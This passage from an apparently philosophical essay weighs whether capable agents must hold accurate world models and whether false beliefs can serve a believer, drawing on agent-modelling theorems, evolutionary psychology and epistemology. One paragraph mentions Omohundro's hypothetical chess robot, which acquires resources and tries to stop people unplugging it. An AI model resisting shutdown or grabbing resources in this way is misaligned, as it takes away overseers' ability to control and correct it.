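For the lever and goals of depth 101, the error bound is 0.065 if the agent is optimal and 0.092 if it achieves only half the best possible success rate. At depth 10,001, even the second agent's error is at most 0.009. So an agent that often fails must still encode an accurate model if it is competent at long enough goals. But if an action has only a one in a thousand chance of some result, the bound at depth 101 is more than four times that chance, so even an optimal agent could be badly wrong about how likely that result is.

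Richens and colleagues tested what happens without the demanding assumption that an agent is competent at *every* goal up to a given depth. They trained agents in randomly generated environments with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to any of them. The models the researchers recovered were still accurate on average as long as the agent did well on average, and the average error shrank as goal depth increased, at the same rate as the theorem's bound.

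Nayebi's *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) proves its result under weaker assumptions. The agent needs only a low average shortfall over a specified family of tasks, and it may choose at random. Suppose the better of two bets wins 75% of the time and the worse one 25%. An agent whose success rate is 2% short of the best possible can be choosing the worse bet at most 3% of the time. If the bets win 51% and 49% of the time, the same agent could be tossing a coin. Its choices therefore reveal much more about what it knows when one bet is clearly better than the other.

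In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and can't see the whole state, provided that δ is below one half. Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough for agents that don't randomise, such as a choice between getting a result a certain number of times in a row and avoiding it a certain number of times in a row. If an optimal agent chooses avoiding a result three times in a row over getting it once, but chooses getting it once over avoiding it four times in a row, the result's probability must be between about 0.28 and 0.32.

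Cifuentes finds it strange that his theorem holds even in an environment where every state looks the same to the agent, so that it can achieve a goal without ever learning that it has. The theorem still holds there because the goals concern the real states, and the agent needs to know the probabilities only to make its first bet, after which it can move at random. If the goals concerned the agent's observations instead, it could be optimal without knowing the underlying world. He adds that the result might also fail if the agent had to achieve its goals quickly.

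All these theorems concern what an observer could work out from an agent's behaviour. Richens and colleagues caution that an agent may not use a model encoded in its behaviour when it plans, and that their proof doesn't support deeper claims about what the agent knows. They also consider an agent that is competent only as judged by its own world model. The same procedure recovers that model whether or not it is accurate, so an agent can be coherent without being accurate. A competent agent has an accurate model because competence here means real success, and the theorem doesn't explain how the agent acquired that model.

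The theorems show that an agent needs a complete world model to pursue a whole family of goals, where the goals in the family together test every action in every state. They don't show that each goal requires such a model. Nayebi says explicitly that no such theorem can show that an agent must draw distinctions its goals never test. He gives an example that applies even to perfect agents. Suppose each of two levers opens a door half the time. An agent can know both probabilities exactly without knowing whether, on an occasion when the left lever failed, the right one would have worked. Another of his results is that tasks that fall into separate blocks favour agents that keep the relevant information in separate modules. If that is right, some families of tasks reward having one general faculty for all purposes and others don't.

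Theorem 2 of the 2025 paper covers the opposite extreme, agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action. To be optimal, such an agent needs to know only which action is most likely to produce the result it wants. Richens and colleagues prove that its choices place no limit on the probability that any given action produces any given result, so it could be optimal for every such goal without a world model.

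### One fixed goal

The grass-counter and Omohundro's chess robot each have a single goal rather than a wide family of goals. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, ask how much the behaviour of an agent with one goal reveals about its world. The goal is to collect as much reward as possible over time, where some states give more reward than others. The agent follows a fixed rule that assigns one action to each state, so with n states and m actions there are mⁿ possible rules. An observer starts out treating all possible sets of probabilities for the environment as equally likely, and then learns which rule is optimal there.

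Harwood and colleagues prove that each rule is optimal in an equal share of the possible environments, because swapping the effects of two actions turns an environment where one rule is best into one where another is. Learning the optimal rule therefore narrows the possible environments by a factor of mⁿ, which is n log₂ m bits of information. This amount is the same whatever the agent's goal is, as long as the agent prefers some states to others.

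In the earlier experiment, with 20 states and five actions, the optimal rule supplies about 46 bits of information about the environment. A full world model consists of 1,900 independent probabilities, so this is about a fortieth of a bit for each. The information shows only which action is best in each state. Harwood and colleagues make no claim about how an agent stores it, and an agent might have it without believing anything. For example, on a line with ten positions and two moves, the rule "always move left" carries 10 bits by this measure, although the system that follows it has no beliefs. Their result covers only optimal agents that don't randomise and have no memory.

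An agent with one goal needs to know much more if its circumstances change. Richens and Everitt consider an agent with a single fixed goal that must do well under a very large range of changes to its environment. The agent is told what has changed but isn't retrained. They prove that its choices then determine a causal model, which includes what causes what as well as how probable things are. If the agent falls slightly short of the best possible results, the errors in the model grow in proportion to the shortfall.

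Richens and Everitt infer an agent's beliefs from the point at which a change to its environment alters its decision. Suppose a man carries an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is at least one half, and a machine makes it rain with some probability and otherwise leaves the weather alone. If he starts carrying the umbrella when the machine's probability reaches 3/8, he must put the ordinary chance of rain at 1/5, because 3/8 + 5/8 × 1/5 = 1/2. The full proof applies mixtures of changes like this to every variable that affects the agent's goal. It holds for almost all environments, but only for decisions that, like carrying an umbrella, don't affect the things the agent is trying to predict. Richens and Everitt expect to be able to remove that restriction.

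Their own example is a doctor who ranks patients by risk and moves to a ward where everyone has received an unfamiliar treatment. She can't experiment on the patients. To keep ranking them well, she has to know how the treatment affects their diseases and how the diseases produce the symptoms she sees. Her goal hasn't changed, but she needs considerable medical knowledge to keep achieving it. A grass-counter who faced snow, drought and returfing would similarly need to know how these affect grass.

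Adapting to changes in an environment can require more knowledge than pursuing many goals in one that doesn't change. Suppose that frost and flattened grass tend to appear together. Richens and colleagues' argument implies that an agent could predict each day from the day before, and pursue any goal in that environment, without knowing which causes the other. It would need to know once a groundsman started rolling the lawn flat. An agent that learned a causal model by adapting to enough changes with one goal could also use it to pursue other goals that depend on the same variables.

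However, the theorem guarantees an accurate model only of the variables that influence the agent's goal. The counter needs to understand frost, but the continuum hypothesis is never relevant to her goal.

These results suggest that Kornblith needs more than the premise that everyone values something. Most people value many things, their circumstances and desires change, and they use the same eyes and memory for every goal, so they have good reason to want minds that are reliable on a very wide range of subjects. A monk whose only desire is to repeat the same prayer in the same cell until he dies has much less reason to want this, even though he values something as strongly as anyone does.

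Like the monk, the chess robot has a single final goal, but its position is different. A chess program that only chooses moves on a board could manage with an accurate model of chess. Omohundro's robot also buys chess books, secures computing power and tries to stop people unplugging it. Its success at chess therefore depends on markets, electricity and human intentions, which can all change, and it needs accurate beliefs about each of them.

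## False beliefs that serve an agent's goals

The grass counter loses nothing by being wrong about set theory, and on other subjects a false belief might help a person. A patient who thinks her illness is milder than it is may sleep better, and a singer who overrates her voice may audition more confidently. A mind that formed whichever belief was more useful, true or false, would then serve its owner better than a reliable one, and Kornblith would be wrong to recommend reliability.

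### A mind that errs only where error pays

Kornblith's case against Stich depends on what McGrath calls the *divergence assumption*, that a cognitive system good at producing happiness will produce beliefs that are "by and large, not true". Kornblith defends the assumption by arguing that systems serving different ends wouldn't all reach the same beliefs. This shows only that the happiness-producing system and a truth-conducive one would differ somewhere, which would be the case even if one of them were wrong about a single matter in a thousand.

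McGrath adds that the assumption fits badly with Kornblith's conclusion. If true beliefs help people get what they want, a system good at getting them what they want will supply plenty of true beliefs. False beliefs about the speed of an approaching car or the edge of a steep drop are unlikely to help anyone, but false beliefs about politics, religion or one's own qualities might. McGrath suggests that someone who agrees with what cultural leaders endorse could do quite well whether or not the leaders are right.

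Suppose a patient needs a treatment that works 60% of the time and is worth 10 units of happiness to her on average. If she knows the odds, she has the treatment but loses 3 units to worry, leaving 7. If she believes she isn't ill, she doesn't worry but skips the treatment, and ends up with 0. If she believes the treatment is almost certain to work, she has it and loses only 1 unit to worry, leaving 9. Kornblith's happiness-seeking shopper, who ended up with burnt toast, resembles the patient who denies her illness. A system that served the patient's happiness would instead give her the false belief that the treatment is almost certain to work.

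Berker makes this a general objection in *The Value of True Belief*. Suppose only happiness matters, and compare a system that forms true beliefs with one that forms whatever beliefs best promote happiness. If a true belief makes its holder happier by leading to a better purchase, the happiness system takes that benefit into account, along with any other effects of beliefs on happiness, which the truth system ignores. So either the two systems form the same belief or the happiness system forms a more useful one. The argument works for any other goal too.

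The objection is sound, but only because Berker defines the happiness system by its success. An investor who buys only shares that are about to rise also does better, by definition, than one who studies company accounts, but nobody can follow the first investor's method. Kornblith can use McGrath's comparison with moral rules to reply similarly that truth-seeking may be the best policy people can follow.

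How far useful false beliefs weaken the argument depends on how well people can tell useful errors from harmful ones. Suppose that accuracy is worth 1 point more to someone than error on 95 subjects out of 100, and that error is worth 4 points more than accuracy on the other five. If she sorted the subjects perfectly and held false beliefs only on those five, she would gain 20 points compared with seeking the truth about everything. If she sorted each kind correctly 90% of the time, she would gain 18 points from useful errors and lose 9.5 from harmful ones, so she would still be ahead. At 80%, she would gain 16 and lose 19, so she would do better to seek the truth about everything.

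Telling helpful false beliefs from harmful ones also takes accurate beliefs. The patient's optimism is harmless only because the treatment is worth having at the real odds of 60%. If the treatment also had severe side effects, the same optimism might lead her to accept it when she should refuse. Someone has to know the real odds to tell the two situations apart, and if the patient knows them, her worry returns. Her doctor could tell them apart for her, but would need the accurate beliefs she lacks. Natural selection could have produced a general tendency to optimism without anyone working out the odds, but it can fit that tendency only to past conditions.

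Kornblith further notes that someone who switches away from a truth-conducive cognitive system can no longer judge its replacement accurately. He adds that this would be a problem even for someone who didn't care how beliefs affect actions.

The note assumes that the new system is mostly wrong. A system with only selective errors avoids part of the problem, since someone who overrates only her driving can still judge toasters, and most of her own habits, quite well. But she can't judge her habit of overrating her driving. Suppose that thinking herself an excellent driver gives her 2 units of benefit a year in pleasure and does 0.5 units of harm through extra accidents. Then her eyesight fails and the harm from accidents rises to 10 units a year. To see that her high opinion now does more harm than good, she would have to recognise that it is false, and while she holds it she will tend to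 blame the other drivers. So a smaller version of the problem Kornblith describes remains, which is the risk that useful errors will persist after they stop being useful.

McGrath concludes that Kornblith has shown that people have good reason to want true beliefs, but not that they have more reason to want them than to want whatever beliefs serve them best. He compares this with an attempt to persuade Glaucon, the character in Plato's *Republic* who asks why anyone should be moral. Glaucon might concede that moral people enjoy a special satisfaction and avoid the strain of keeping up a pretence, and still insist that some people have more reason to be amoral. Kornblith therefore still needs to know how often false beliefs benefit the people who hold them, and how.

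### Cautious error

Some false beliefs help an agent only in ways that a true belief could have. Berker mentions someone who gets the time of a flight wrong and so avoids a crash, and notes that a true belief about the danger would also have saved the passenger. In other examples too, it is worth checking whether a true belief would have helped as much.

Suppose an animal that hears a rustle in the grass loses 1 in missed feeding if it flees, and 100 if it stays and a predator catches it. Staying has an expected loss of 100 times the chance that the rustle is a predator, so the animal should flee whenever that chance exceeds 1%. If 2% of rustles are predators, the animal loses 1 by fleeing and an average of 2 by staying. An animal with an accurate credence of 0.02 will flee every time, even though 49 of every 50 flights are unnecessary. An animal that is certain every rustle is a predator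 will also flee every time, so its false belief gives it no advantage.

The false belief becomes a disadvantage when conditions change. On a windy day, perhaps only one rustle in 200 is a predator. The accurate animal stays and loses 0.5 on average, while the other flees and loses 1. During a famine, an animal might lose 5 by fleeing instead of 1, so fleeing is worthwhile only if the chance of a predator is above 5%. At 2%, the accurate animal now stays and loses 2 on average, while the other still flees and loses 5.

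The *error management theory* of the psychologists Martie Haselton and David Buss predicts that when one kind of mistake harms reproductive success more than another, natural selection will favour minds biased towards the less harmful one. They used it to explain why men apparently tend to overestimate women's sexual interest in them, since missing a chance to reproduce would have harmed an ancestral man's reproductive success more than a fruitless courtship. Stich had argued similarly that an animal that wrongly thinks a food is poisonous only misses a meal, while the opposite mistake may kill it.

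In *The evolution of misbelief* (2009), the psychologist Ryan McKay and the philosopher Daniel Dennett question whether such cases involve false beliefs at all. They point out that people look before crossing a road even when they are almost sure that nothing is coming. This behaviour reflects the belief that there *might* be a car, which is true even when there isn't one. If people had to bet their lives on whether the road was clear, they would probably bet that it was, because either mistake would be fatal. Natural selection could make an animal act cautiously under uncertainty without distorting its beliefs.

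False beliefs help a creature that has no degrees of belief and acts on whatever it believes. Over 1,000 rustles, 20 of which are predators, such an animal loses 2,000 units if it always believes that nothing is there, but only 1,000 if it always believes there is a predator, even though that belief is wrong 98% of the time. As with the brown and green berries, this limits the accuracy premise to minds that can represent uncertainty, or at least act as if they could.

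An animal that flees too readily benefits from its bias, but each mistaken flight still harms it. McKay and Dennett compare it with an oversensitive smoke detector, which is better than one that misses fires but worse than one that catches every fire and never gives a false alarm. An animal that could hear the difference between a predator and the wind would flee 20 times in 1,000 and lose only 20 units.

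### When other people can tell what you believe

Good's theorem about free evidence assumes that asking a question doesn't change the state of the world. That assumption can fail when other people know how much someone knows and act accordingly.

Suppose Ann and Ben will inherit £100 if they can agree how to divide it, and nothing if they can't. Ben could irrevocably instruct his lawyer to refuse any division that gives him less than £90, and write to tell Ann. If she reads the letter, her best choice is to accept £10. But if Ben knows that Ann never opens her post, he knows she would keep asking for half and his instruction would leave them both with nothing. So he doesn't give it, and they split the money equally, which leaves Ann £40 better off than if she read her post. The economist Thomas Schelling made this kind of reasoning famous in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960).

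Ann doesn't believe anything false, and her ignorance helps only because Ben has an accurate belief about it. If he wrongly thought that she read her post, he would instruct his lawyer and they would both lose. Ann could read everything and do just as well if she could visibly commit herself to accepting nothing less than half. So the case refutes the claim that free information never hurts, but only for people whose ignorance others can see and who have no other way to commit themselves.

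In other cases, the belief is false. McGrath mentions Derek Parfit's point in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that someone who is bad at deceiving others might be worse off if he always did what was best for himself. In Parfit's story, a man's car breaks down in the desert at night. A stranger stops, and the man promises him a large reward for a ride home. Once the man is home, paying will only cost him money. He is *transparent*, meaning that he can't deceive others. If he never acts against his own interests and knows this, he can't promise sincerely, and the stranger drives off.

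In Derek Parfit's hitchhiker case, a man stranded in the desert promises a stranger a reward for driving him home, and the stranger will help only if he believes the promise. If the man won't in fact pay but wrongly expects to, the stranger will believe him and rescue him. A man who keeps his promises would also be rescued, and his belief that he would pay would be true, but the mistaken man is better off by the amount of the reward. He can't choose to make this mistake, however, because if he remembered his plan to deceive himself, he would know that he wasn't going to pay. The case is a counterexample to the idea that accurate beliefs always serve an agent better, though it requires a stranger who can read what the man expects but can't foresee what he will do.

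The biologist Robert Trivers thought that natural selection had favored self-deception. If animals gain by deceiving one another, they also gain by detecting deceit, and an animal that believes its own lie won't give itself away. McKay and Dennett report that this idea became close to orthodoxy among evolutionary theorists, although few people had tested it. One objection is that an animal that believes its own lie about where the food is can't find the food itself.

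McKay and others also ran an experiment in which groups of strangers talked briefly, and then each person played one anonymous round of the prisoner's dilemma with every other member of the group. In this game, each player can gain by cheating a cooperative partner. Afterwards, each player could choose one partner with whom to double the stakes. Players were less likely to choose people who scored high on a questionnaire measure of self-deception. The findings, which McKay and others call preliminary, suggest that self-deceivers seem less trustworthy, if anything, which is the opposite of what Trivers's theory predicts.

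### Beliefs that comfort, motivate or heal

Levinstein's result connecting accuracy with good decisions assumed that credences affect a person's life only through her choices. That assumption fails for the worried patient, because her estimate of the odds makes her feel better or worse whatever she decides. A belief can also change the chance of the event it is about.

Suppose an athlete's chance of winning a race is 0.2 plus a fifth of her credence that she will win, because confidence makes her run harder. The only accurate credence is 0.25, since 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.25. If she raises her credence to 0.9, she is badly overconfident, but her chance of winning rises to 0.38, which no accurate belief could give her. The same overconfidence would mislead her in other decisions. For example, she would pay up to 90p for a ticket that pays £1 if she wins, although it is worth 38p.

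The psychologist Albert Bandura thought that most people benefit from overestimating their abilities, within limits. People who judged their abilities by what they could do routinely would seldom fail, he wrote, but they wouldn't make the extra effort to surpass themselves. McKay and Dennett suggest that an athlete may need to believe she will win gold to have any chance of silver or bronze.

Placebos are a more familiar case, in which patients given a sham treatment get better because they expect to. The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey argues that a full immune response uses up resources the body may need later, so the body does better to hold back until there are signs that help has arrived. Doctors and medicines are usually reliable signs, and a sugar pill triggers the same response. McKay and Dennett therefore regard the placebo effect as a by-product, just as our liking for saccharine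 is a by-product of our taste for sugar. They ask whether natural selection favoured false beliefs as such. Whether or not it did, the false belief that the pill contains a drug still serves a patient's desire for her pain to stop.

### The evidence on positive illusions

McKay and Dennett consider delusions, religious beliefs, self-deception and placebos, but find only one good candidate for false beliefs that evolved because they were useful, which psychologists call *positive illusions*. Taylor and Brown (1988), in *Illusion and Well-Being*, challenged the prevailing view that mental health requires accurate perception. They described three illusions as normal in human thought: an inflated opinion of oneself, an exaggerated sense of control, and unrealistic optimism about the future. They argued that these illusions promote the ability to be happy and to care about others. Taylor and Brown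 (1994), in *Positive Illusions and Well-Being Revisited*, explain that the idea grew out of Taylor's earlier research with cancer patients.

There is little doubt that people flatter themselves. *The better-than-average effect in comparative self-evaluation* (2020) pooled 291 samples with more than 950,000 participants to study people's tendency to rate themselves above the average peer. McKay and Dennett report that even drivers hospitalised after accidents tend to consider themselves better than average. In other research they cite, 95% of people judged their partners more favourably than the average partner, and 86% of parents credited their own child with more good qualities than the average child. Some of these people are right, and the ratings reveal an error only because most people can't be above the middle of the group.

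It is harder to establish whether the illusions do any good. The most striking evidence that McKay and Dennett cite comes from a study of gay men who had been diagnosed with AIDS about a year earlier, in the late 1980s, when few patients lived long. Two-thirds had died by the end of the study. Men who scored high on a measure of realistic acceptance of death typically died nine months earlier than men who scored low, even after the researchers controlled for age, symptoms, self-reported health and time since diagnosis. But the study was observational, and some of the men who accepted death may have sensed a decline that the health measures missed. In that case, the decline would explain both their acceptance and their earlier deaths.

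Taylor et al. (2003) looked for a biological pathway between self-flattery and health. Healthy adults who thought unusually well of themselves had lower resting levels of the stress hormone cortisol, and their hearts responded less to stress and recovered faster. Psychological resources accounted statistically for the link with cortisol, but the study found no clear explanation for the cardiovascular results. When Sedikides (2022) set out to pool the research on bodily health for the first time, in *Self-enhancement and physical health*, he described it as still unclear whether self-flattery is associated with better health.

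There is much more evidence about happiness. *Self-Enhancement and Psychological Adjustment* (Dufner, Gebauer and colleagues, 2018) is a meta-analysis, which statistically pools many studies, covering 299 samples and 126,916 people. It defines self-enhancement as the tendency to hold unrealistically positive views of oneself. The most direct way to measure this is to compare people's views of themselves with an outside standard, such as their estimates of their own intelligence with their test scores. Most of the studies relied instead on questionnaires about narcissism, socially desirable answers or comparisons with others.

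| What researchers compared with self-enhancement | Studies | People | Strength of the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reported well-being, all measures of self-enhancement | 237 | 117,141 | 0.18 |
| Self-reported well-being, self-enhancement measured against an outside standard | 25 | 5,589 | 0.20 |
| Well-being as judged by other people | 29 | 4,760 | 0.12 |
| Later well-being, allowing for earlier well-being | 10 | 1,432 | 0.14 |

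The first three figures are correlations, where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one. A correlation of 0.18 is small: if both traits follow a bell curve, a person in the more self-flattering half of the population has about a 56% chance of being in the happier half, compared with 44% for everyone else. Happiness may itself make people think well of themselves, so the last figure, a regression coefficient, comes from an analysis that allows for how happy people already were. Dufner and colleagues found that self-enhancement still predicted later well-being. This supports a causal reading, but only ten studies contributed to the result, and something else that changes over time could explain part of the link.

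People who flatter themselves may also exaggerate how happy they are, so ratings by other people are important. In analyzing those ratings, Dufner and colleagues excluded three studies that found a negative link of −0.17. Those studies measured self-enhancement by subtracting other people's ratings from a person's own. Observers who like someone tend to rate her as both talented and happy, so subtracting their rating of her talent from her own makes happy people look less self-flattering than they are. The exclusion seems justified, and the three studies included only 437 people, so leaving them out can't have changed the average very much.

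The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack objects on his blog, Replication Index, that one of Taylor's studies was far too small and found no significant correlation between its measures of self-enhancement and peers' ratings of mental health. The blog's *How to Build a Monster Model of Well-Being* (2021) adds that two self-ratings may be linked only because the same person filled in both, and that the few studies using other people's ratings suggest an effect "at best small". The meta-analysis doesn't really contradict this last point, since a correlation of 0.12 lowers the 56% to 54%.

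Self-enhancement has mixed effects on relationships. Dufner and colleagues found that strangers valued self-enhancers more on first meeting them, but people who had known them for a long time did not. People who overrated their competence and drive struck others as more capable and less warm. An inflated self-view might therefore help someone who mainly wants to impress at interviews more than someone who mainly wants lasting friendships.

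It is also not obvious that the falsity of these beliefs contributes to any benefit. Humberg, Dufner and colleagues (2019), in *Is accurate, positive, or inflated self-perception most advantageous for psychological adjustment?*, tested six competing hypotheses with data from five studies and 2,823 people, comparing people's views of their reasoning and vocabulary with their test scores. Most measures of adjustment depended mainly on how favourably people viewed themselves. The evidence generally went against the hypotheses that accurate self-knowledge or slight exaggeration is best. Roughly speaking, a woman who rates her reasoning at 7 out of 10 will be as well adjusted if she deserves a 4 as if she deserves a 7.

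McKay and Dennett argue that thinking one's children are unusually clever may help one care for them, and that it would help just as much if they really were. On this view, flattering beliefs about oneself or one's children are useful but false only for people whose abilities or children fall short of them. For these people, no accurate belief would help in the same way.

Specialists disagree with McKay and Dennett from both sides. Millikan (2010), a philosopher whose account of biological function they had used, doubts that even positive illusions qualify as evolved false beliefs. Wilson and Lynn (2010) think that useful belief depends heavily on false belief, but that positive illusions are a weak example of this. McKay and Dennett take a middle position in their reply, *Our evolving beliefs about evolved misbelief* (2009). Their original article had ended by acknowledging that misinformation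 generally leads to harmful mistakes.

In *A Luxury of the Understanding* (2013), the philosopher Allan Hazlett argues that true belief isn't always best for the believer. His main examples are flattering opinions of oneself and of one's friends and partners. If the small benefits in the meta-analysis are real, they support him and refute the accuracy premise as a claim about all the effects of beliefs, but not as a claim about choosing. A driver who is happier for being overconfident still does worse whenever she relies on her opinion of her driving to decide whether to overtake.

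These findings also bear on the question McGrath left open, whether people can be accurate about some subjects and mistaken about others. To some extent they evidently can, since people who overrate their charm and their children still judge distances and prices well enough for daily life. This weakens the reply that human minds can't be selective in this way. But nobody designed this mixture of accuracy and error to suit a particular person's aims, and nothing in the evidence suggests that she could improve it by choosing what to be wrong about.

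## Whether usefulness gives a reason to believe

A reliable mind might be useful to nearly everyone without anyone having a reason to give up a particular unjustified belief. Kornblith relied on the normative step to argue that there is always such a reason.

### Two questions about reasons

McGrath separates two questions that Kornblith ran together. One is why a person should care whether his beliefs in general meet epistemic norms. The other is how a particular piece of evidence gives him a reason for or against a particular belief. In McGrath's example, he thinks his cat is outside. Then his wife remarks how cute it looks asleep on the bookshelf, and he turns and sees it there. The first question is why he should want to be the kind of person whose beliefs follow the evidence. The second is why seeing the cat is a reason for him, now, to stop believing it is outside.

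The toaster story answers the general question. Kornblith seems to have thought it also answered the particular one, because he says that criticism of a belief gives its holder a reason to drop it, and then immediately says that we must explain why the holder should care about such criticism.

Some particular reasons do depend on a general one. Suppose McGrath could park illegally in a half-deserted Kansas town where his car would be in nobody's way. The law arguably gives him a reason not to park there, but only because he has a reason to care about obeying the law in general. By contrast, a tiger's being dangerous is a reason to fear it, whether or not fearing dangerous things is generally beneficial. Kornblith's account explains particular reasons for belief only if evidence gives us reasons in the way the parking law does.

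### Seat belts and evidence

McGrath uses seat belts to examine how a general reason might produce a particular one. He has a good reason to be someone who always wears a seat belt in a moving car, and he feels some pressure to wear it even when moving his car from the driveway to the quiet street outside his house. A crash is very unlikely, so his reason to wear it on this occasion must come from his reason to have the policy. Similarly, a reason to be someone whose beliefs generally meet epistemic norms might give him a reason to hold each belief that meets them.

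One difficulty is that Kornblith writes of reasons to *care about* and *favour* reliable ways of forming beliefs. A reason to want something seems to lead only to other reasons to want things, such as a reason to want to believe that the cat is on the bookshelf, rather than a reason to believe it. McGrath thinks Kornblith can avoid this by starting from a reason to *be* a person whose beliefs meet the norms.

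McGrath thinks the weakness of the derived reason is a more serious problem. In the driveway, his reason to wear the belt is so weak that an uncomfortable strap could outweigh it. We should expect this when the benefit of a policy is spread over many occasions. If always wearing a belt is worth 10,000 units to someone who makes 20,000 journeys, the average journey accounts for half a unit, and a few yards of quiet street for far less. People form many more beliefs than they make car journeys, so the derived reason for any one belief should be even weaker. But evidence that rules a claim out is a very strong reason not to believe it, and he thinks it is plausibly conclusive.

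The reason to follow a policy in a particular case would be stronger if a single lapse would end the policy. Someone who knew that he would never wear a seat belt again if he skipped it today would have as much reason to wear it today as to keep the habit. But habits rarely depend on one occasion, and a person who believes one thing against the evidence usually still follows the evidence elsewhere.

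Reasons derived from a general policy also differ from reasons that come from the particular situation. On the crowded highway from Philadelphia to New York, the drive gives McGrath a reason to wear a seat belt, whatever his habits are. If someone asked why he bothered to wear one in the driveway, he would naturally mention his policy. If someone asked why he no longer thinks the cat is outside, he would say that he can see it on the bookshelf, and it would be odd to add that reliable beliefs help people get what they want. In this respect, his reason for the belief about the cat is like his reason on the highway.

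Kornblith could resist the point about strength. He accepted that securing world peace would be worth some epistemic impropriety, so he didn't think evidence outweighs everything else. When people call evidence conclusive, they may mean only that no other evidence could outweigh it, which leaves open whether an uncomfortable strap could. The reason may also seem strong partly because a person looking at a cat on a bookshelf can't believe that it is outside, even if someone offers him money. But this reply doesn't address the reason's character, because even a weak reason seems to come from the sight of the cat and not from the benefits of a policy.

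Asbjørn Steglich-Petersen and Mattias Skipper defend an account that avoids policies. They derive the reason to believe a claim from a reason to have a true belief on that question. Stronger evidence gives a stronger reason because it makes believing the claim more likely to result in a true belief. McGrath objects that, on this account, a person's interest in the question also affects the strength of the reason. Suppose we multiply the person's interest by the probability that the claim is true, and two people wonder whether a bridge is open. One urgently needs to know, an interest of 15, and her evidence makes it 60% likely that the bridge is open. The other is mildly curious, an interest of 10, and his evidence makes it 90% likely. Both get a reason of strength 9 to believe that it is open, though his seems clearly stronger. Steglich-Petersen and Skipper have a response to this kind of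 objection.

The philosopher Luis Oliveira suggested to McGrath that whatever justifies the general policy might also justify each belief directly, so reasons might not need to pass from the general to the particular. On Kornblith's account, what justifies both would be the satisfaction of the person's goals. McGrath replies that even if not believing the truth about some matter would clearly serve someone's goals best, strong evidence would still give her a strong reason to believe it. For example, figures showing that a treatment works 60% of the time give the patient who does best by overrating it a reason to believe that it does, even though believing this makes her unhappier.

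### Kelly's objection

In 2003, Thomas Kelly argued against epistemic instrumentalism using a case in which the believer has nothing at stake. Kelly says he doesn't care whether Bertrand Russell was left-handed, and no goal he has, "cognitive or otherwise", would go better if he believed the truth about it. But if he comes across strong evidence that Russell was left-handed, he has a strong reason to believe it, as strong as if he had gone looking for the evidence. Kelly concludes that reasons for belief don't depend on the believer's goals. Philosophers call this argument the *too-few-reasons objection*, because instrumentalists seem to recognise fewer reasons than there are.

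In the seminar handout *Against Epistemic Teleology, Pt. 1* (2011), Berker considers several replies an instrumentalist might make to Kelly. One is that Kelly does want the truth about Russell, but other desires outweigh this one. That could explain why someone avoids hearing how a film ends, but Kelly has no competing desire about Russell's handedness. Another reply is that beliefs aim at truth, so anyone with a belief about Russell thereby aims to get it right. Kelly answers that hearts aim to pump blood, but it doesn't follow that everyone with a heart aims to have one that pumps blood. The reply also doesn't cover someone who has the evidence but hasn't yet formed a belief.

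Adam Leite replied to Kelly in 2007 that someone has a reason to follow the evidence about Russell because the rule of *always* following the evidence serves his goals over time. Côté-Bouchard reads Kornblith as taking the same approach, except that Kornblith counts all of a person's goals, not just the epistemic goals that Leite counts. Kelly defended his objection in a reply to Leite the same year.

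The appeal to rules has a familiar weakness. In *There Are No Norms of Belief*, Papineau (2013) remarks that the reasons for adopting a good rule of thumb don't show that you should stick to it where those reasons don't apply. If Kelly somehow knew that Russell's handedness would never matter to him, the general benefits of following evidence would give him no reason to follow it here, unless one lapse would weaken the habit. Even if some reason carries over, it is the sort of reason McGrath has in his driveway. Leite's approach can therefore preserve the claim that Kelly has *a* reason, but has trouble explaining why the reason is strong.

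Mark Schroeder's reply has the same problem. He suggests that a mistake about the number of Jupiter's moons might lead to other mistakes and eventually stop a woman called Mary from getting the new shoes she wants. Her desire for shoes would then give her some reason to be right about Jupiter. But very few errors carry through a long chain of beliefs, so the reason would be tiny.

### What the instrumentalists keep and give up

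Côté-Bouchard distinguishes the content of epistemic norms from the source of their authority. Kelly's case most threatens instrumentalists about content, who hold that the norms require people to take the means to their epistemic ends. Kelly has no epistemic end that concerns Russell's handedness, so on this view no norm would apply to him, and a baseless belief about it wouldn't count as unjustified. Appealing to his other goals can't help, because serving his desire for money would make a belief practically rational, not epistemically justified.

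Kornblith's claim is about the authority of epistemic norms, meaning whether we have reason to follow them, so he can agree that the norms apply to Kelly whatever Kelly wants. He can then look for the reason to comply among all of Kelly's goals, or in the long-run benefits of complying. This preserves the ordinary judgement that a baseless belief about Russell is unjustified. But it allows that a belief could be unjustified while its holder has no reason to give it up, which Kornblith began by denying. In other work, Côté-Bouchard argued that the authority is universal because everyone necessarily has the goal of acting on genuine reasons, which requires following epistemic norms as a rule.

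#### Goals a person should have

In his 2014 defence of instrumentalism, Christopher Cowie counts the goals people *should* have as well as the ones they do have. On this view, Kelly could still have a reason to believe if he ought to care more about the truth than he does. Someone whose only desire is to count blades of grass could also have one, because she presumably ought to want other things too.

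Côté-Bouchard asks where this "should" comes from. If a person should have a goal because it serves her other goals, the account still depends on her desires, but it gives no reason to someone whose desires are few and simple. If she should have the goal regardless of what she wants, the account no longer depends on desire. Kornblith complained that philosophers who think everyone ought to value science couldn't say why, and Cowie's account could be open to the same complaint about the goals that people should have.

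Steglich-Petersen's 2018 account has a similar structure but demands less of the believer. He holds that evidence for a claim makes believing it permissible but not obligatory. A person ought to believe the claim only if he also has a practical reason to find out whether it is true. For example, someone with a strong reason to find out whether a lawn-repair product harms the environment should believe what the evidence supports. Nobody needs to care about Russell's handedness, and Steglich-Petersen accepts that a person who ignores evidence about such things does nothing seriously wrong. He therefore gives up the judgement that Kelly relies on.

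Cowie also argues against the *intrinsicalists*, who think it is a basic fact that evidence gives reasons for belief. Beliefs that fit the evidence are very useful. Cowie thinks intrinsicalists must treat it as a striking coincidence that following the evidence both has a special authority over belief and is useful, whereas instrumentalists explain the authority by the usefulness. Intrinsicalists can explain part of the overlap, since evidence tends to lead to truth and people who act on true beliefs tend to succeed. They would still have to explain why truth and evidence have this authority. The coincidence is also less striking because false beliefs are sometimes useful.

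#### The aims of a community

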